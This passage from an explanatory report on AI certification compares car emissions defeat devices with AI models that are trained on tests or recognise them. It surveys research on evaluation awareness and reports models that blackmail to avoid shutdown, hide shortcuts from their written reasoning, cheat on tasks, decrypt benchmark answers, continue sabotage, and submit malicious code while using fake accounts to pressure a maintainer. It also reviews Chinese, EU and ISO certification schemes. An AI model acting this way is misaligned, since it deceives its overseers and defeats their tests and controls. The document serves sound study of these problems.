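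An on-road test also has limits. It excludes extreme temperatures and altitudes, and it can't include every style of driving. Cockerill pointed out that a narrow ban on defeat devices becomes less troubling as the test comes to resemble ordinary use, because less driving is left outside it. But the ban is still needed, because a tester may have to connect equipment to the car's computer to collect data, and the car could use that connection to detect the test. Under the EU's 2016 rules for the road test, a function therefore counts as a defeat device if it changes the car's emissions or performance when the data is collected.

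## AI systems that are trained on the test or recognise it

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model can behave better under test than in use without anyone programming it to. Developers train a language model on text and examples, reward the responses they prefer, and then test the result, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The model may pass without having the target property, even if its developers were honest and wanted that property as much as the certifier did.

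Training may fit a model to the test's cases, so that it behaves well in those but in few others, or the model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. Suppose the vendor of the bank's agent trained it on thousands of scenarios like the ones at the gate. The agent might handle such cases correctly with real customers too, and fail only when a money launderer tries something the scenarios left out. Suppose instead that the agent checks names more carefully when it thinks the customers are simulated. It could then miss a real sanctions match after catching an identical one in the simulation. New kinds of scenario would expose the overtrained agent, but they might not expose the agent that recognises tests, because it might recognise them as tests too.

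### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests that placed AI models in fictional workplaces and gave them a reason to act unethically. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models not to behave like this. The experiments mainly used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given a reason to. The average rate across the three behaviours was 22%.

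The researchers first tried training on the test, or something very close to it. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on these helped surprisingly little, but it worked much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. The researchers then tried quite different scenarios, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

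| Training data (a token is a word or part of one) | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

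The models in the last two rows would earn the same certificate, but their results differed in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the audit results, while training on test-like scenarios did not. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The same thing happened in a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

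Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice carries over because it teaches reasons as well as correct choices. In one step of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers say that they can't fully explain these effects and that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

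A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its cases, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of their training data on the three tests, so they chose even the advice data partly by the scores on those tests. The separate audits are better evidence that the improvement is real, provided that the researchers didn't also use them to choose the data.

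Models can also learn about a test from published descriptions of it. The researchers chose models whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so that none could have learned about them this way. Certification standards are normally public, and a model trained after a standard appears may well have been trained on its text. Nessler and colleagues objected to fixed test sets because engineers remember them, but a model might have learned the test even if its engineers had forgotten it.

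### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it to find out how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

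A certifier who counted the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, but much of it would have come from the model mentioning its shortcuts less often rather than taking fewer of them. Google had not intended to produce a model that kept quiet about its shortcuts, and it cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

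This was a single accidental run, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it suggests a problem with requiring clean reasoning for certification. Developers would have a motive to train for clean reasoning, and the more they did so, the less the certifier could learn by reading it. Anthropic's test-like scenarios raise a milder form of the same problem, because the training there at least acted on behaviour.

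### How often models suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. O'Brien warns in the policy report *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may use this awareness to seem less capable, or safer and more cooperative, than it is. Models from several developers can already distinguish tests from real use quite reliably.

Models seem to have become much more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2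 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

These figures come from different tests and don't form a single trend. The 96% may include cases in which the model raised the possibility of a test and then dismissed it. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found explicit awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often, or only that it writes about its suspicions less often.

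Anthropic has tried to get round this by examining the model's internal states, a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A reviewer with tools for reading those states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

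Anthropic accepts that a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the company's conclusions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company said that such suspicions make the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published before that model's release, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

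That report uses more than behavioural tests to argue that its models have no severe, pervasive fault that Anthropic has missed. Its four grounds are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that these models received, and the alignment assessment. If the models' awareness of being tested undermines the assessment, the argument depends more on the other three grounds, and Anthropic says that two of those make such a fault only "somewhat unlikely".

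cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how often its model is aware of a test but says almost nothing about how far, or in which direction, this changes its behaviour. A buyer needs that second figure too.

### When suspicion makes a certificate misleading

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share a of cases when it suspects a test, and in a share b when it doesn't. Let s be the share of test cases in which it suspects a test, and u the share of real cases in which it does. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

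> misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in the test = (s − u)(b − a)

The test result misleads only if the model suspects a test more often when it is being tested than when it is in use, and this suspicion changes its behaviour.

The 96% is an estimate of s alone. The model described earlier gave forbidden advice in 1% of conversations with signs of monitoring and in 20% of the others, and so in 18.1% of real ones. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, a tester would measure a rate of about 1.8%. But if it also suspected a test in 96% of real cases, the rate in use would be about 1.8% too, and its certificate would be accurate for as long as it kept suspecting tests that often.

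There is good evidence that b and a can differ. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

The size of the effect seems to vary a lot between models, even successive versions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. So b − a was about 4 percentage points for the first model and 27 for its successor. The true difference could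 be larger, because the models may have suspected a test even without the line. The work took a couple of days and covers only one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a certifier who measured the effect on Fable 5.1 and assumed it would stay small would have badly underestimated it for Fable 5.2.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so a certificate based on those tests would have understated how safely the models behaved in use.

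Hsu and Arnesen traced much of this to what the models thought the test was about. The gaps were largest for models that most often misstated its purpose. In an experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Certification schemes normally publish what they test, which is a problem if AI systems can be trained on the test or recognise it. Two agents that are equally careful in use may get considerably different scores if one has read the standard and the other misreads the exercise. The difference would reflect how well each agent understood what the examiner was looking for.

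### The target was real

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though nobody came to harm in any of the runs.

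The model often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation to find out whether this belief explained the attack, and concluded that the model's reasons for believing the people were simulated were invalid. AISI (2026) also told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall.

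For this behaviour, b − a looks close to zero. The model may have correctly disbelieved what it was told, since the replays were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence that makes this explanation less likely: the model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Disbelief is still possible, because a model's answer to a question may have little to do with what guided its earlier actions. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

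They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a certifier followed this advice, a developer couldn't get a failure dismissed by pointing to a sentence in which the model supposed that nothing was real.

Later Claude models attacked less often in the study's replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. According to the technology site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this, so a certificate listing only that rate wouldn't show whether training had made the models safer.

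A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Even if a model is careful whenever it believes its actions have consequences, its owner still relies on it to recognise when they do, and in these incidents the people who ran the exercise were themselves mistaken about that.

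### Hubinger's argument about behavioural tests

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described the underlying problem before most of this evidence existed. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he distinguishes testing whether a model *could* do something if it tried from testing in what circumstances it *would* try.

Hubinger argued that if a tester only gives a model tasks and watches, the result is trustworthy on either question only if the model isn't deliberately performing for the test. For questions of ability, the tester can relax that assumption by training the model on the task and seeing how well it then does. A model that already had the ability would find it hard to keep hiding it during such training. He thought this would be especially hard when the training uses worked examples, though that requires somebody who can supply them.

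Training a model is not a good way to test what it would choose to do, because the training changes those choices. A tester who trained a model to behave well and then found that it did would have learned little about how it behaved before. Hubinger therefore expected that tests of alignment would eventually have to draw on an understanding of the model's internal workings.

His distinction divides AI certificates into two groups. A certificate that a model *can't* write malicious software could rest on behavioural tests, if the tester has trained the model on that task and it still fails. A certificate that a model *won't* sabotage its owner's research depends on the assumption that the model isn't behaving well only because it is being tested, however many scenarios it passes. The rule of three does not account for this, because if a model behaves well only when tested, a million clean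 trials are no more informative than ten.

A model can sometimes get the right answer on a test of ability without using that ability. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which takes considerable skill, but not the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

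### How far the argument reaches

Hubinger's argument is about what a pass can establish. A failure is much easier to interpret, since a model that wanted to look safe would have no reason to blackmail anyone in a test it recognised. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found none that began sabotage unprompted. When it placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The failures are informative whether or not the models suspected a test. Opus 4.7's result is harder to interpret, and AISI names increasing evaluation awareness as a concern.

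Researchers can also partly check the assumption that a model isn't changing its behaviour for the test. They can add or remove signs of a test, as peralice did, or compare the model's behaviour in the test with its decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the behaviour barely changes, a pass is stronger evidence. Such checks are the best answer to anyone who would dismiss all behavioural tests, and they may be good enough for most present systems.

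Removing the signs of a test works less well against a model that behaves well unless it is sure it is in real use, a case that Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss in *Plan B for Alignment*. Even if every sign were removed, such a model still wouldn't be sure, so its behaviour wouldn't change. Its behaviour would depend on its *deployment awareness*, or ability to recognise real use, which nobody has rigorously measured. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model would seldom be sure.

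Such a model would also behave well in most ordinary use. The buyer's risk would be concentrated in the few situations that no tester could convincingly imitate, which may be the ones with the most at stake. No experiment described here has found a model with this policy but, as Hubinger pointed out, a behavioural test would be expected to find nothing whether or not a model had it.

His preferred remedy, looking inside the model, is still at an early stage. Anthropic's readings of a model's internals can connect awareness of a test to a particular choice, which watching behaviour alone could not do, but researchers have not yet used them to estimate how the model would have acted without that awareness. Better training might also help, by giving models reasons to behave well that apply whether or not anyone is testing them. Kutasov, Hubinger and their co-authors tried this, but they conclude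 that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

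## What present AI certificates and laws certify

Present AI certificates and laws require much less than proof that a model will never choose to do something catastrophic. Depending on the scheme, a company must reach a score on a set of questions, run its business in a certain way, build a system that meets broad requirements such as accuracy, or argue from evidence that its system meets them. China's rules for chatbots and image generators come closest to a certificate defined by passing tests.

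### China's question banks

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set pass rates in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and submits the report when it registers the service with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has the same pass rates and took effect on 1 November 2025.

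Under both documents, an answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Some, such as promoting terrorism or violating someone's privacy, would appear on most countries' lists. Others, such as harming the national image or inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, are political. When a Chinese service is described to a foreign buyer as "safe", the word covers these political risks too.

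| What the assessor examines | Smallest sample | Threshold | What can go wrong in a passing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |
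| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 unacceptable items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |

A service that gives exactly 100 unacceptable answers passes, though at 95% confidence its true failure rate on such questions could be nearly 12%. The questions are about risky subjects, and most users ask about other things, so a service that fails one test question in ten won't necessarily fail that often in ordinary use.

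The thresholds are averages over many risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose a company builds question banks of the minimum size, with 2,000 questions about risks in general and 500 that the model should refuse. The first bank must include only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, and the second only 20. A model that writes terrorist propaganda whenever anyone asks, but handles every other question correctly, can give at most 50 unacceptable answers in the first test, half the number allowed. It fails the second test only if the random sample of 300 questions includes more than 15 of the 20 on terrorism, so it passes about 95% of the time.

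A regulator who read the individual answers would presumably object, and could cite the main text of the 2025 standard, which requires services to refuse obviously extreme questions and mentions no exceptions. The 95% figure appears only in an appendix of reference methods, whereas the 2024 document made it a requirement. A model that answers one extreme question in 300 therefore breaks the rule as written, but an assessor using the appendix would record that it complies.

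The test of questions the model should answer is a sensible precaution, because without it, a model that refused everything would do very well. The questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and beliefs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

The company also writes the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. Its rules for building the banks don't require the company to keep the final test questions out of training. The banks should be updated at least once a month, which would help if the new questions were substantially different, but a company could still pass by training on its own bank.

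TC260 also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no pass rate for any of these. A reader can infer from a passing report that the model's answers reached the thresholds on the required kinds of questions. When the company has assessed itself, the report is a declaration in ISO/IEC terms. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative, so someone is answerable if it is false.

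### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a pass mark. Most of its requirements apply to two kinds of "high-risk" system. Some are part of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The others are used for purposes the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition.

The *provider*, the Act's term for the company that supplies such a system, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it and keep records. The system must be transparent enough for its users, allow people to oversee it, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. These requirements include both processes, such as keeping records, and properties of the system, such as accuracy.

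Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. For emotion recognition and other biometric systems, they can do so only if they have applied the official European standards. Otherwise they must bring in a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national government. The quality of the standards matters more because following them lets these providers avoid an outside inspection.

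A buyer who sees the declaration knows that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for the claim that its system complies. The strength of the evidence for that claim depends on what checks the provider did, and for most listed uses, nobody independent has to check the system before it is sold.

### A presumption is not evidence

Words like "suitably accurate" leave providers unsure what to do, so the Act relies on *harmonised standards*, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof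 to public authorities.

A presumption determines who has to produce evidence and who wins if nobody does. Unlike evidence, it doesn't make a claim more or less likely to be true. Courts presume that defendants are innocent, but that presumption is not evidence that they are less likely than their neighbours to have committed the crime.

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act shows that a provider's legal position can improve without giving customers any new reason to trust its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the two main European standards bodies had published EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published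 its decision in the Official Journal. A provider that had followed the standard since the summer gained a better legal position that day, although its staff, procedures and AI systems were the same as the day before.

Conversely, a provider may have excellent test results from real use but no presumption of conformity, because it followed its own method. The provider then has more legal work to do, even though its customers have good evidence.

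Suppose 100 providers follow a future standard on the quality of training data, and 20 of them still fall short of what the law requires. If the authorities have time to investigate ten providers chosen at random, they will find about two of the 20. The other 18 are still presumed to comply and look just like the 80 that do.

The presumption may still be reasonable. Experts write harmonised standards to fit the law, and a provider that has followed one has probably done much useful work. A buyer can treat following the standard as some evidence of compliance. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the standard is and whether anyone checked that the provider followed it, and the legal presumption does not add to it.

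The presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements, according to the text of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. EN 18286 can therefore give a provider at most a presumption about its quality management, not about the accuracy of its recruitment software. Even a full set of standards would support only a presumption that systems meet the law, which does not establish that they behave well in use.

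The Act also applies this kind of presumption to assessors. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements for notified bodies. An authority could therefore presume that the assessor is competent and that the product complies, without having tested either.

### Late standards and new dates

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, due by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By that date only EN 18286 was ready, and the rest were still in development.

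European Union lawmakers responded by postponing the obligations in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026. According to its preamble, the burden on companies is heavier because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up supervision and conformity assessment. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, as reported in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

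The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the availability of standards, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. If a standard is still missing in December 2027, a recruitment firm will have to show that it meets that part of the law without a presumption of conformity.

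A separate chapter of the Act covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. It points their developers to a Code of Practice, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can provide the presumption of conformity. Authorities therefore don't have to assume that a developer following the Code complies with the law, even if it does.

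Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are made. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open. Openness matters to anyone who relies on a standard, because the committee's discussions may be the only place where anyone has explained why a requirement should make systems safer.

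### ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates for companies

The best-known international AI certificate is for organisations that meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard ISO and IEC published in December 2023. To earn it, an organisation must set up, use, maintain and keep improving a system for managing its AI work. An auditor examines how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. The organisation does not have to show that any of its models reaches a particular score.

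A company also has some choice about which safeguards the auditor will find in place. According to slides from the British standards body BSI (2026), the standard's requirements apply to processes, and companies can select many of its *controls*, or specific safeguards. One certified company may have adopted all the controls on training data while another has left some out. A customer therefore learns more from the list of controls a company selected than from its certificate.

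BSI compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act, which sets out the quality system that a provider of high-risk AI needs. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matched the Act's requirements for a legal compliance strategy, procedures for reporting serious incidents, or communication with the authorities. The only match it found for monitoring a product after its sale was a general evaluation of the organisation's performance. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, reports that the EU's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

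EN 18286 fills these gaps because it was written for Article 17, but it is also a process standard. Like TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system, certification to it lets a reader infer that the company has a method for dealing with problems, but not how many problems its products have.

### What testing found that the documents had missed

The small study *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) gives some idea of what an assessor can miss when reading documents. It involved software for an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records visitors' faces as they watch a film, which changes according to whether the software detects anger, fear, calm or surprise.

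The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue has no single pass mark. An assessor answers detailed questions and gathers evidence to argue that the system is trustworthy in six respects, including fairness, reliability and data protection. In earlier work, the researchers had applied the catalogue to the original software mainly by examining its documentation. This revealed one serious gap. Nobody had recorded the age, sex or race of the people in the training pictures, so nobody could check whether the software treated people of different ages, sexes and races equally.

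They then rebuilt the software and tested it. It was right about 54% of the time, in line with the documentation and well above the 25% expected from guessing. But its *confidence*, the probability it gave to the answer it chose, was only about 27%. Even when it was right, it spread its probabilities almost evenly over the four emotions. The documents contained nothing false, but they reported accuracy and left out confidence, and the installation could not distinguish a firm answer from a near-guess.

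The software's low confidence may partly reflect how the researchers converted its outputs into percentages, as well as any real uncertainty. The original training method rewarded the software for favouring the right emotion but did not train it to produce meaningful probabilities.

The researchers improved the network and the data and assessed the system again:

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
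|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | not measured | 45.6% |

They concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The gain in accuracy is probably real, but they changed the test pictures as well as the software, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.

The rise in confidence is a more doubtful improvement. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all the software's answers, it is about ten percentage points higher than the software's accuracy. The new version therefore seems to have replaced confidence that was too low with confidence that is too high. Confidence should match accuracy so that users can tell when to trust an answer.

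The result for people over 70 is more worrying, because the software fell well short of the 60% overall accuracy that the researchers required. They accepted this because they could find no more pictures of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. That is defensible for an art installation, where a mistake sends a film in the wrong direction. Autischer and colleagues say the problem would have to be solved before the software could be certified for other uses. A reader who saw only "meets the fairness criteria" would not know about the low accuracy or why it was accepted.

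The researchers had time to assess only two of the six respects, and they were judging their own work. The study covers one small system, so it can't show how often reading the documents would miss such faults. It does show that two assessors using the same catalogue could reach different conclusions about the same software if only one of them ran it. The researchers also found the catalogue useful during development, because its questions led them to look for faults that they could then repair.

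### Accountants, engineers and the White House

Some newer schemes come from professional bodies and insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, reportedly partnered with the company to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

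Business risk overlaps with safety. An agent that leaks customers' medical records harms those customers and exposes the company to lawsuits. But some harms cost the company little, such as when an agent treats some people slightly worse and they never find out. This review is meant to tell a company what its agent might cost it, so a member of the public who wants to know whether the agent is safe for everyone should check what the reviewers counted as a risk.

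The IEEE Standards Association, part of the engineers' professional organisation, runs *IEEE CertifAIEd*, a programme with ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These broad criteria are harder to check than a score, because two assessors may disagree about whether a design is clear enough to be called transparent.

IEEE also offers a professional certification under the same name. A consultant who holds it has shown knowledge of AI ethics but may work on systems that no one has assessed.

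In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

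The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Until the standards appear, hiring an auditor shows only that someone independent will examine the company. The subject of the standards suggests that the audits will cover how companies control their work, as with ISO/IEC 42001, and not how a particular model behaves.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What its definition contains | Who vouches for the result | What a reader may infer |
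|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Test results, plus rules on data and procedures | The provider or an assessor | The model reached the pass rates on questions of the required kinds |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process | An outside auditor | The organisation manages its AI work and uses the controls it selected |
| EN 18286 | A process | The provider, or a notified body where the law requires one | The provider has a quality system designed for the AI Act |
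| White House Accord | A process (standards due January 2027) | Outside auditors | Nothing yet about any model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Properties and processes | The provider, or a notified body where the law requires one | The provider accepts legal responsibility for the claim that the system complies |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Properties, stated as ethical criteria | IEEE's programme | A person, organisation or system has satisfied IEEE's criteria |
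| Fraunhofer catalogue | An argument from evidence | Whoever carries out the assessment | The assessor found the argument convincing for the respects examined |
| AICPA and AIUC certification | A review of business risk | An independent reviewer | Someone outside the company has examined what its AI might cost it |

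## How AI certification could give real assurance

Few of these schemes would let a bank predict how its agent will treat real customers. A certifier could give more assurance by changing what the standard requires, what the certificate contains, how the tests work and who pays for them. After the sale, someone can also monitor the agent in use, and an insurer can promise to pay for its mistakes.

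### Require the property and argue for it

A certification scheme could require the result buyers want, such as a bank's screening system missing no more than one sanctions match in 1,000. Test results would then only be evidence that the system meets the requirement. If the certifier learned that none of the test names had accents, it would have a reason to refuse the certificate, whereas under a standard that requires only a 95% pass rate, a system that reached that rate would still qualify.

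Someone then has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers in several industries do this in a *safety case*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a report that sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough for a particular use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A very short one for the bank might look like this:

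| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank misses no more than 1 in 1,000 sanctions matches among new customers |
| Context | This version of the agent, with the bank's own settings, and a separate name-matching program that rechecks every applicant overnight |
| Argument | The agent misses at most 1 match in 100, and the program misses at most 1 in 10 of those, so both miss at most 1 in 1,000 |
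| Evidence | Testers planted 300 sanctioned names among the applications. The agent found all 300 and the program found 285 |
| Assumptions | The planted names resemble real ones, the agent treats them as it treats real ones, and the two checks don't fail on the same names |

The argument and the assumptions together make up the linking claim, and writing them down lets critics challenge it. In this case, a critic should start with the multiplication, which assumes that the agent and the program miss names independently. By the rule of three, 300 names without a miss support the claim that the agent misses at most 1 in 100. But because the agent missed none of them, nobody has seen how the program handles names that the agent misses. If both read the names from a database that has stripped the accents, they may miss the same people. The bank would then miss up to 1 match in 100, ten times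 the rate it claimed. It could repair the case by letting the program read the original applications and testing it on names that earlier versions of the agent had missed.

Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. The researchers point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. Engine makers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but that is one piece of evidence among many. The researchers want safety cases to begin with a model's design and continue until its retirement.

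OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release. If OpenAI both writes and accepts a safety case, a buyer still has to trust the company's judgement of its own argument.

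A safety standard can be as definite as a pass rate if it is set at "no more than 1 in 1,000" instead of something vague like "safe enough". A regulator might still fairly object that two assessors could read the same safety case and disagree. But test-defined schemes also depend on judgement. Somebody judged that 0.95 was a suitable threshold for the Trust Certificate, and a buyer can't see the reasons. A safety case gives the reasons in writing. It can also contain tests with pass marks fixed beforehand, so that any disagreement can be limited to what the results show.

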